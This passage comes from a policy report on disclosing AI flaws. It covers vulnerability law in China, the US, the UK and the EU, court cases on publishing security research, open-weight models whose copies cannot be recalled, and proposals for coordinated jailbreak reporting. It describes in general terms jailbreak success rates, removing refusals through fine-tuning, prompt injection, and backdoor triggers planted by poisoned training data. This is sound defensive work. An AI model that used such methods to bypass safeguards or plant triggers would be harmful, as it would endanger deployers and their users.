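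The American researcher is in a better position, because the rules cover providers and operators in China and probably don't bind a person who found and published the flaw in another country. But the researcher can't stop the robot company from passing on the report.

Observers disagree about the purpose of the Chinese rules. The official aim is to get vulnerabilities fixed. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, describes duties to patch vulnerabilities promptly and to help users take precautions. The rules also require providers to keep a reporting channel open and log the reports for at least six months, and they encourage rewards for finders. More than a third of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel, so parts of the rules would be an improvement elsewhere. Schneier's first impression was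 that the rules blocked the trade in cyber-weapons but left researchers free to tell foreign companies about flaws.

Dakota Cary and Kristin del Rosso warned in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the Chinese state learns about flaws before anyone has fixed them and can pass them to its own hackers. Lawfare, where they discussed the report, describes the rules as supporting efforts to stockpile vulnerabilities for attacks. Microsoft had suggested something similar in 2022, when it linked Chinese state groups' increased use of unpatched flaws to the first year of the rules.

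Both accounts could be true, since the same report can help a ministry press a company for a fix and help an intelligence service break into foreign computers. The official aim doesn't explain why the ministry needs every report within two days, when the company may not have reproduced the flaw yet. But an increase in attacks after 2021 is weak evidence that these reports were the cause, because Chinese groups could have found or bought the flaws themselves.

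Even a researcher who fears the second possibility has little reason to skip the private report, because publishing the exploit would also give it to China's security services, and to every other country's. It is better to send the company only what it needs to reproduce the flaw and to set a short deadline, since an embargo protects users less if a government hacking team may already know about the flaw.

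It is unclear how the rules apply to jailbreaks. DeepSeek replied to CERT/CC that a jailbreak isn't an architectural vulnerability. A company that takes this view might conclude that it has nothing to report to the ministry.

### The finder's own legal risk

Much of a finder's legal risk comes from testing, before there is anything to publish. Testing a chatbot means using a company's computers, usually under terms that forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, whereas someone who buys a robot and takes it apart at home is working on their own property.

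In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the second offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that it covers people who enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to access. Breaking a chatbot's terms of use is therefore less likely to be a crime than before, though the court did not settle whether a contract can put parts of a system off limits. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting, and a later administration can change it.

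An American copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, adds another risk because it forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. An exemption covers good-faith security research, but it is temporary. *Policy Pulse* reported in August 2026 that the Copyright Office had begun the process of deciding which exemptions will apply from 2027 to 2030, and was taking comments until 28 September on four petitions to renew exemptions for security research. The current exemption remains in force in the meantime.

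The exemption protects a researcher who bypasses a lock, but it doesn't cover distributing tools for doing so, which the law bans separately. A researcher could therefore lawfully break the robot's software protection, publish an article about the flaw, and still face a claim for releasing a program that lets others break it too. This is another reason to publish the explanation and keep the code private. Publishing the explanation may also carry some legal risk, which Niels Ferguson feared when he withheld his work on Intel's video encryption.

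Copyright law is poorly suited to research on how models behave. In 2024 the US government refused to create a copyright exemption for studying bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office thought the main obstacle to this research was the companies' control over their own services, such as their power to suspend an account, which an exemption would not change.

British law gives finders less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research, and it makes supplying a program or data an offence if the supplier believes somebody is likely to use it to commit a computer crime. A finder who publishes a working exploit and warns that criminals will probably use it comes close to stating that belief. *Policy Pulse* reported that when the House of Lords began detailed work on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 1 September 2026, the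 proposed amendments included one for a review of whether researchers should have a legal defence. Even if Parliament accepts that amendment, researchers would have no defence until Parliament changed the law again.

The European Union leaves most of this to its member states. A 2013 directive requires them to punish illegal access, and the supply of hacking tools when the supplier intends people to use them for crimes. This test is more lenient than the British one, because a finder who publishes to warn users doesn't intend an attack. Member states differ in how they treat the testing. Belgium has protected good-faith researchers since 2023, on conditions that include reporting promptly to the national cybersecurity centre and not publishing without its consent. Latvia's defence ministry consulted on protecting researchers too in August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. The EU's Cyber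 Resilience Act encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but does not require either.

The Belgian conditions guarantee that at least one public body is told about the flaw even when the developer doesn't answer the finder's report, but the finder gives up the freedom to publish that CERT/CC leaves to the people who report to it.

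Where the law offers no protection, a finder has to rely on the company's promise. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because a researcher can't test a hosted model without an account. HackerOne has since written a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. But a promise binds only the company that makes it, not prosecutors or other companies whose technology is inside the product.

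### Two court cases on whether researchers could publish

Two European courts have ruled on whether a company could stop academics from publishing a security flaw, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both cases concerned secret encryption methods in small chips, not AI. Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult worked on the papers in both cases.

The first chip was the Mifare Classic, made by the Dutch company NXP. Transport systems used it in travel cards, including London's Oyster card, and many organisations used it in door passes. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out its secret encryption method and found that they could copy cards. They told the Dutch government and NXP in March 2008 and planned to present a paper in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them, arguing that the paper would infringe its rights in the secret method and endanger the systems that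 relied on the chip.

The court refused to block publication in July 2008. It gave great weight to the researchers' freedom of expression and to the public's interest in learning about a serious weakness. It also held that any damage to NXP would result from making and selling a flawed chip, not from an article describing its flaws. The researchers presented their paper as planned.

Volkswagen and other carmakers used the second chip, Megamos Crypto, to prevent thieves from starting a car without its key. Verdult, Barış Ege and Garcia, who was by then at the University of Birmingham, found weaknesses in the chip and planned to present them in August 2013 at the USENIX security symposium in the United States. They had told the chip's manufacturer about the weaknesses roughly nine months before the conference. Volkswagen and Thales, the company that owned the encryption method, went to the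 High Court in London.

In June 2013 Mr Justice Birss ordered the researchers not to publish the method until a full trial. His decision depended heavily on how they had learned it, which was by extracting it from a program that a third party sold online for working on car keys. He thought the seller had probably obtained the method improperly, and that the researchers had paid too little attention to that possibility. He accepted that they could have lawfully worked out the method by examining the chip itself. He also weighed academic freedom against the safety of millions of cars, and noted that the researchers had declined to publish a version without the sensitive parts.

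The two sides negotiated instead of going to trial, and the paper appeared at the 2015 symposium with one sentence removed. Volkswagen gained a two-year delay, but this may have helped the owners of affected cars less than it helped the company, because nobody can easily replace a chip in millions of keys and cars in that time.

The two courts applied the same European right to freedom of expression, so the difference between their rulings probably comes more from the facts of each case than from the country. Radboud's researchers had worked out the method by their own testing, while the later team had relied on a source the judge considered suspect. An AI researcher who finds a jailbreak by talking to a chatbot is closer to the Radboud case, while one whose attack depends on leaked source code or a stolen system prompt is closer to the later case, however carefully they publish.

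Both were early rulings made under time pressure, and neither binds an American court. But the London order covered a paper meant for an American conference, and two of the researchers who wrote it were from a Dutch university. Choosing a foreign publisher therefore doesn't put a finder beyond the reach of courts at home. The companies that went to court in London were different from the one that received the original report, so a finder can reach an understanding with one company and still face legal action from another.

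A developer that ignores its email is less likely to ask for an order like this, because it must first know about the planned publication. A final warning would inform it, but finders still do better to send one. They should keep records of how they discovered the flaw and whom they told, because a judge may ask about both.

### Making a developer act: the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act gives the robot company legal duties, wherever it is based, because its products are on sale in the EU. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the first duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Most of the rest follow on 11 December 2027.

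Since September, a manufacturer has had to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in its product to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without the owner's permission. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy being available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents and inform the affected users.

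A finder's email does not trigger these reporting rules, and neither does publishing an exploit, until someone attacks with it. The Act states that flaws found through good-faith research should not be subject to mandatory notification. If the American researcher writes to the robot company on 1 October and publishes on 16 November, the company can ignore both without breaking the rules.

Suppose the company then reads on the morning of 20 November that burglars have used the exploit to watch people's homes through their robots. A media report or a customer's complaint can start the deadlines, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), and the duty applies even to products the company no longer supports. The early warning would be due by the morning of 21 November and the fuller notification by 23 November. The final report would be due 14 days after a remedy exists,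 so a company that never repairs the robot would never reach that deadline.

Manufacturers also need not report exploitation they already knew about before the reporting duty began, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Chinese companies must report every vulnerability to the state within two days, while the EU requires reports only of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. Under the EU's narrower rule, governments learn of fewer secret flaws that they could misuse, but they also get no early notice that a developer is ignoring a report.

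A finder can fill part of that gap by reporting directly to a national team or ENISA. The Act allows anybody to do this voluntarily, and a report does not by itself increase the finder's liability. This right applies only from December 2027, although ENISA planned to open voluntary reporting in its online system sometime after 11 September 2026. The teams may handle manufacturers' compulsory reports first. If attackers are already using the reported flaw, the national team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay, so a silent company would hear about it from a public authority.

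The Act becomes much stronger in December 2027.

| | From 11 September 2026 | Added from 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, and inform users | Repair vulnerabilities without delay, publish a contact for reports and follow a disclosure policy |
| Importer | No new duty | Tell the manufacturer about vulnerabilities, and tell authorities about serious risks |
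| Authorities | May inform users of an exploited vulnerability if the manufacturer does not | May order repairs, withdrawal or a recall, and impose fines |

Under the Act, a manufacturer's contact point must not rely only on automated tools. That could help finders such as Barton-Cooper, whose only reply from xAI was an automated message. But the Act sets no deadline for replying to a finder. It requires the company to deal with the vulnerability, which the company could do without ever writing back.

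The importer may be the most useful new contact for a finder who gets no reply from a developer abroad. Under the Act, an importer is a person or company established in the EU that brings in a foreign company's product, so authorities can reach it even if the manufacturer has no European office. An importer that learns of a vulnerability must tell the manufacturer without undue delay and, if the risk is significant, must also tell the authorities immediately. The manufacturer may pay more attention to a business that sells its products than to a stranger.

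If the manufacturer still does nothing, a national authority can investigate the product and order the manufacturer to repair it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the manufacturer does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the product in its own country, and other member states normally follow unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months. In urgent cases, the Commission can impose measures across the EU.

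Authorities can also consider non-technical risks, such as a manufacturer's links to a government that can legally demand company data. China's reporting rules might count against a Chinese company, even though the company must follow them.

Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and importers up to €10 million or 2%. Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe may be difficult. A sales ban is easier to enforce, at least against shops, but it does little for people who already own the robot. Robots placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the repair duties unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially, but the reporting duty still covers them.

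Many AI products are outside the Act. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, the Act covers software people download but not software they only use remotely, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A robot or a desktop code editor is therefore covered, while a chatbot opened in a web browser generally isn't. Organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

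Jailbreaks probably fall outside the reporting duty even when the software is on the user's own computer. The duty applies when an attacker uses a flaw in a system without its owner's permission, and a person who jailbreaks a model on their own laptop is the owner. Prompt injection fits this description much better, because the attacker gives instructions to a system that belongs to somebody else.

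## Models whose weights cannot be recalled

Once a developer has released a model's weights for download, there is no way to roll back all the copies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks. By contrast, from December 2027, EU authorities will be able to order a manufacturer to recall an unsafe robot. Someone who finds a weakness in released weights may therefore have no fix to wait for, even if the developer responds.

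### Why a repair does not reach the copies

As with the backdoored image classifier, copies of the old file keep working after the developer releases a new one. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists this permanence as a benefit of open models, because nobody can later restrict a user's access, but the same is true of models with serious flaws.

A company may also fine-tune its copy of a model, which means training it further on its own data, and release the result under a new name. Because this changes the weights, the original developer's corrected file can't simply replace the new version. The company would have to repeat its training, starting from the corrected file. Anyone who has since altered the company's version would have to wait for that before redoing their own changes.

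Zingg and colleagues also doubt that developers can offer a good patch. They can try to make a model forget something or train it to refuse more requests, but these cheap methods are not robust. A robust repair would probably require retraining the model, which is expensive. Anyone with the weights could still cheaply remove the new model's refusals.

### Faults in model files and in the software around them

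Some flaws in open models are much easier to fix because they are outside the weights. Deployers can convert an unsafe model file to a safer format or, as in the SGLang cases, update the software that runs the model once a fix exists.

People go on using model files with known faults. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, that a public security database had flagged. Some could run malicious code when a program loaded the file, while others had hidden changes to their structure or unsafe operations that ran during use. A search of public GitHub code for the models' names found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in more than 5,000 projects. The study also found 419 fine-tuned versions of flagged models and over 1,200 online applications that referred to them.

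One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had about 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 applications, and people had made 24 fine-tuned versions of it, some in the same unsafe file format.

These figures are a rough guide to the danger. A project may name a model without loading it, and a scanner can be wrong, but the search also missed whatever companies run privately because it covered only public code. Nguyen and colleagues examined the common ways developers used the models and found no sign that the code checked where a model came from or made it safe before using it. If developers keep using models with faults they could remove by converting a file, they will probably be no quicker to give up a model whose flaw is in its weights.

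### What can still be done

The best time to repair an open model is before its release, while the developer has the only copy. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had an interest in that comparison.

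After release, the developer can publish a better version, which helps new users and anyone willing to switch. A company that runs an open model in its own service can do more, by filtering inputs and outputs and limiting which tools the model can use. It has to set up and monitor these controls itself, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* explains. The filters protect that company's customers, but they don't restrain a criminal who runs a private copy without them.

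A hosting site can put a warning on the model's page or remove the file. Removal is a significant barrier to casual misuse, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although determined people can still get copies elsewhere. The site would do better to remove the file and leave a warning than to delete the whole page, because deployers are most likely to look there for news of a flaw.

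If none of this is enough, the remaining advice is to stop using the model, which works for a deployer who hears it and has an alternative.

### Who runs these models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor code editor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory.

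Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the machines of service providers in the United States. It uses them for, among other things, an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' finding that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. So even a conscientious developer might have no list of customers to warn. A finder could at least have learned from the news that Airbnb used Qwen, because Airbnb's chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap".

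Anysphere's use was harder to discover. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that the company released a coding model, Composer 2, and only later disclosed that it was built on Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Until then, someone who found a flaw in Kimi had no reason to write to Anysphere, and users of Anysphere's Cursor would have had no reason to think that a public warning about Kimi concerned them.

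The committees' chairmen want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, so their account of the risks calls for some care. Their evidence about which companies use which models is stronger, because it comes partly from the companies' own records. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, but fine-tuned Chinese models are plentiful. NIST, the US standards agency, found in 2025 that on public sites they outnumbered the combined contributions of the major American providers by some measures, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

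The committees warned that people can rename a model and put it in other products without disclosing its origin, and that replacing these renamed models can take months. An American open model would cause the same difficulty. The committees' recommendations include an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would help with flaws as well as with the committees' worries about China, because deployers could check whether a warning applied to their products.

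### Who can be told in place of a silent developer

Many other people can do something about a flaw in an open model, but each can help only some of those at risk.

| Whom the finder could tell | What they can do | Who remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The site that hosts the file | Add a warning or remove the file | People who already have a copy |
| A company that runs the model for others | Add filters, change versions and tell its customers | People who run their own copy |
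| The maker of a fine-tuned version | Retrain or withdraw that version | Users of the original and of other versions |
| A large deployer | Restrict or replace the model | Everyone outside its service |
| The maker of software for running models | Fix the way the software loads files | Users affected by a flaw in the weights |
| A coordinator or government evaluator | Confirm the flaw and contact organisations that might ignore a stranger | Deployers nobody knows about |

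Private notice can work well for a new model with few users, but it works much less well once people have modified the model and others have built on those modified versions.

Suppose ten companies fine-tune an open model, ten others fine-tune each of those versions, and ten more fine-tune each of the resulting versions. Each maker has an 80% chance of labelling its version with the name of the model it came from. The finder can trace a version to the original only if no label in the chain is missing. Half of the makers who receive a private warning act on it, and each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the details.

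| Versions removed from the original | Versions made | Makers the finder can trace | Makers who act | Total recipients so far | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8% |
| Two steps | 100 | 64 | 32 | 72 | 52% |
| Three steps | 1,000 | 512 | 256 | 584 | Over 99% |

By the third step, the finder has written 584 letters, and the makers have dealt with 292 of the 1,110 versions (26%). The details have almost certainly also leaked. The finder could reduce the harm from a leak by leaving the method out of the letters, but a warning without the method is usually safe enough to publish.

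Few models have this many descendants. The 419 versions that Nguyen and colleagues found came from a pool of almost 17,000 flagged models. But they traced the versions through labels that uploaders provide, so they would have missed any version whose maker didn't name its source.

A catalogue number could help if it followed a flaw from one model version to the next. The CVE system doesn't do this for models, and according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), AI still lacks a widely accepted standard for classifying its weaknesses. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for recording the components of AI systems, reports that one common software inventory format can attach a CVE number to a component but doesn't show which models depend on that component. Model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models, don't include CVE numbers.

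The proposal would link and digitally sign the records of a system's code, settings and weights, so that a deployer could see whether a new CVE in a software library affected its model. A flaw in the weights is a harder case because fine-tuning might remove it, weaken it or leave it untouched. Even with a complete record of which models were derived from which, the finder would only know which versions to test.

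Researchers have written little about how to report such flaws. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of security research on language systems, found that none of the papers it covered reported whether the researchers had attempted coordinated disclosure. Most of the work concerned open models, which may have no maintainer. The survey still recommends disclosure for these models, because people who know about a risk can decide whether to accept it or reduce it. One of its examples is a dataset that put every model trained on it at known risk of producing illegal material. Nobody could patch all of those models, but a warning could still help their users.

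### Whether to publish a flaw that nobody can fix

A finder who promises not to publish until released weights are fixed may never be able to publish. CERT/CC lets finders withhold life-threatening vulnerabilities until few vulnerable systems remain, but nobody can count the remaining copies of an open model.

Secrecy also protects open models less because an attacker can study them in private. Someone who attacks a hosted chatbot needs an account, and the company may notice thousands of strange requests. Someone with the weights can try as many attacks as their own computer can run. The finder therefore can't learn from the developer or anyone else whether criminals already know about the flaw. Zingg and colleagues point out that knowing the weights can also make attacks more successful.

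Deployers have a strong claim to know about the flaw. They chose the model, they answer to their own customers and, unlike the developer, they can still add a filter or switch to another model. The Dutch court that allowed publication of the Mifare flaw gave similar weight to the public's interest in learning about a serious weakness, although the chip's owners, unlike some deployers, knew where their product came from.

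The argument against publishing is that the exploit will stay usable for as long as copies of the model do, so the number of months exposed in the earlier calculation of harm has no upper limit. Publication may embarrass the developer into improving its next model, but it can't make the current one safe. Attackers can also keep the old version on purpose because of its weakness. A finder who withholds the exploit can still publish it later, but can't take it back once it is public.

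Warning deployers usually doesn't conflict with withholding the exploit, because a warning can tell them which versions have the flaw and what to do without including the attack. The two aims conflict when deployers need the attack itself, usually to test whether their own altered version is affected.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, suggests a way to limit that conflict. Its public material includes cleaned-up prompts and scoring rules but leaves out the most dangerous details. The affected companies and the paper's reviewers can see the full transcripts in confidence. They can also receive a digital fingerprint of the restricted files, which reveals nothing about the contents but lets them check later that nobody has altered them. The arrangement suits a hosted model better than an open one, because with an open model thousands of strangers could reasonably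 claim to be affected.

### Refusals that anyone can remove

Suppose a finder discovers that further training removes the refusals of a new open model, and the developer doesn't reply. A long embargo would be pointless, because researchers already know that this is true of open models in general, and publishing it would tell attackers almost nothing. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing the refusals from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

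The finder should still be careful about posting an altered copy that no longer refuses. It would amount to a ready-made tool for people who lack the money or skill to alter the model themselves. The risk depends on what the model can do. A copy of a weak model may add little to what criminals already have, but Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber exploits by itself. The finder can prove that the alteration works by reporting how often the model refused before and after it.

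Deployers gain little from the altered copy either, because the likely victims don't use their service. The House committees cite breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are evidence that criminals use open models, but they don't show that this attacker needed a published bypass.

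### A hidden trigger

The case for a public warning is much stronger if the model has a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes it approve a payment it should reject. The victims are the deployers and their customers, and they can act on the warning. According to Zingg and colleagues, a few poisoned documents in the training data are often enough to plant such a trigger.

It is hard to prove who planted the flaw. The developer may have planted it deliberately, or may have collected documents that somebody else had poisoned. A private report is still worthwhile, but if the developer is responsible, its silence could be deliberate too. Developers who have reporting programmes usually say they accept this type of flaw. Piao and colleagues found that data poisoning and other attacks specific to models were eligible in over 80% of mentions, far more often than jailbreaks.

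The finder should name the exact files affected, describe the effect and advise deployers to stop using the model for tasks where the effect could do harm. The case for revealing the trigger is less clear. A deployer who knows the phrase can block it and can test whether a fine-tuned version still responds to it, so the phrase is more useful to defenders than the text of a typical jailbreak. But the person who planted the trigger may at first be the only attacker who knows it, and publication would give it to everyone. By the earlier calculation, if attacks rose tenfold, publication would reduce the harm only if more than 90% of deployers blocked the phrase.

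A sensible order would be to warn everyone at once and give the trigger privately to hosting sites and large deployers. The finder could publish the trigger later if there were signs that attackers were using it.

### An attack that also works on closed products

An attack discovered on an open model may also work on closed ones, much as the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 note worked on several companies' chatbots. In that case, an embargo is still useful because it gives the closed models' developers time to protect their users.

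If the attack also works on other companies' closed products, the finder should report it to those companies and observe their deadlines, even if the open model's developer has been silent for months. One developer's silence is a poor reason to expose other companies' customers. Once the closed products have defences, or the deadlines have passed, the finder faces the same choice about publishing as with any other flaw in an open model.

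An attack that works on one model may or may not work on another. The simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models, but Fasano and colleagues didn't test every closed product. A finder who can't test a product without breaking its terms of use can ask its developer or a coordinator to test it.

### How government evaluators report on open models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, regularly reports the weaknesses of open models without publishing attacks. In 2025 it ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines and tested them with public jailbreaks. The models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

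CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the method in more detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's cooperation. It wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and kept them private. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported results for the one that worked best on each model. It measured how often the model complied and how much relevant detail the answers contained.

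The second measurement mattered because the jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a finder who only counted refusals could have exaggerated the danger. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tests where it had to develop an exploit step by step. A deployer can use that finding without seeing the prompts.

CAISI also tested the model against prompt injections in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 public attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and published only how the success rate changed during the search. An ordinary finder with a new attack could report it in much the same way.

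Using public jailbreaks keeps the risk of publication low, because attackers can already get them, but it limits what the results show. CAISI describes its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since users could remove its refusals altogether. CAISI also tested the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, as someone running their own copy would normally use it. The comparison is fair for that deployer but less informative about Z.ai's hosted service.

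The assessment doesn't mention any private notice to Z.ai. Notice matters less for rates based on known attacks than for a new exploit, but sending the company a copy shortly before publication would still have let it correct mistakes.

Evaluators can also report before the weights are out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model's weights. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defenders. Four days is too short to retrain a large model, but Moonshot could still have postponed the release, which it could no longer do once people had downloaded the weights.

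The British institute has also published how much effort an attack took while describing its effect only in general terms. According to *Policy Pulse*, the institute reported in April 2026 that experts had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request in its test. Someone who finds a flaw in an open model could also report how long the attack took to develop, which would give deployers some idea of how soon somebody else might find the flaw.

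## Proposals for a disclosure coordinator for AI

CERT/CC already accepts reports about AI products, but it built its procedure for software, where experts can usually agree on what a flaw does and whether a fix has worked. Since 2025, researchers have proposed new bodies and tools for flaws in AI models, and the large AI companies and the US government have made their own arrangements. Most of these depend on developers choosing to take part, so they are hard to apply to a developer who never replies.

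### One centre for flaws that many models share

An attack that works on one model often works on others, but many people who find such an attack tell only one developer. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises a 2025 paper in which they and 32 co-authors tried to solve this problem.

They want finders to fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, finders should also say how often the bad answers appear. They also want developers to run protected reporting programmes. Anyone could report a flaw anonymously and follow its repair, and the developer would promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken the programme's rules.

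Longpre and Appel's most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass each one to everyone who might need to act, including suppliers of training data, developers, sites that host models, companies that build apps on them, and government agencies. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the length of the delay and help handle requests to extend it. Longpre and Appel suggest no standard length.

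Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the Center as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. A developer who ignored a report would have an embarrassing gap in its record, like a blank entry in a CERT/CC note. In April 2025 the researchers were discussing a pilot of the Center with possible partners and planning a prototype website for reports.

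### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

Several of the same researchers released a demonstration of such a website, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026. Longpre and colleagues had first surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three allow anonymous reports, nine offer a way to make a flaw public and eight coordinate with other organisations. Only Anthropic's form and CERT/CC's do all three, and Anthropic's accepts reports only about its own systems. CERT/CC was therefore the only one of the twelve that suited a finder who wanted to stay anonymous while someone else dealt with an unresponsive developer.

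The forms also vary widely in length, from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on MITRE's. The people who receive reports said they urgently need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about this.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some of the security researchers tested early versions of the FLARE-AI reporting form by submitting real flaws they had found. Finders wanted a short form but recipients wanted detail, so FLARE-AI requires six fields, offers up to 30 and shows only those relevant to the case.

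FLARE-AI produces a report in a format that other organisations' software can read. The finder decides whether to download it and send it privately or to choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the product and the type of flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more of filling in forms.

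FLARE-AI lets finders state in their report whether and when they intend to publish, but it does not set a date or write a public warning. Finders can get that help by sending the report to CERT/CC. *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, by Carnegie Mellon University, explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's case platform, and that CERT/CC specialists review the report and contact the affected companies "if warranted".

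At its launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it gave finders a list of where to send the report, and finders had to send it themselves. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would do more of the work itself. It would accept jailbreaks of released models all year from users and researchers. It would check each submitter's identity and have them sign a confidentiality agreement, then grade the jailbreak on a common scale. Outside specialists would examine the model's answers to see whether they were as dangerous as they looked.

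The clearinghouse would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share defences, for example by hosting collections of jailbreaks for training their filters. After the embargo, it would help finders publish under their own names and would pay them a reward funded by participating developers. It would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took.

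In return, finders would give up the freedom to publish at any time, which CERT/CC allows them. The clearinghouse would instead hold them to the limited confidentiality terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for bounty programmes. A finder could still discuss the flaw in general terms after a set period, even if it hadn't been fixed, which matters most when a developer doesn't respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how long the period should be.

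The identity check may put off some useful finders. Someone who has broken a chatbot's terms of use might report a jailbreak under a pseudonym but not hand over a passport. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and reserve rewards and access to shared jailbreaks for people whose identities it had checked.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, prefers a government-run process. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency that also has a defensive role. The two bodies would receive jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, grade the risk and authorise public disclosure. The finder would need the government's permission to publish, and CNAS proposes no deadline for that decision.

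### Agreeing how serious a jailbreak is

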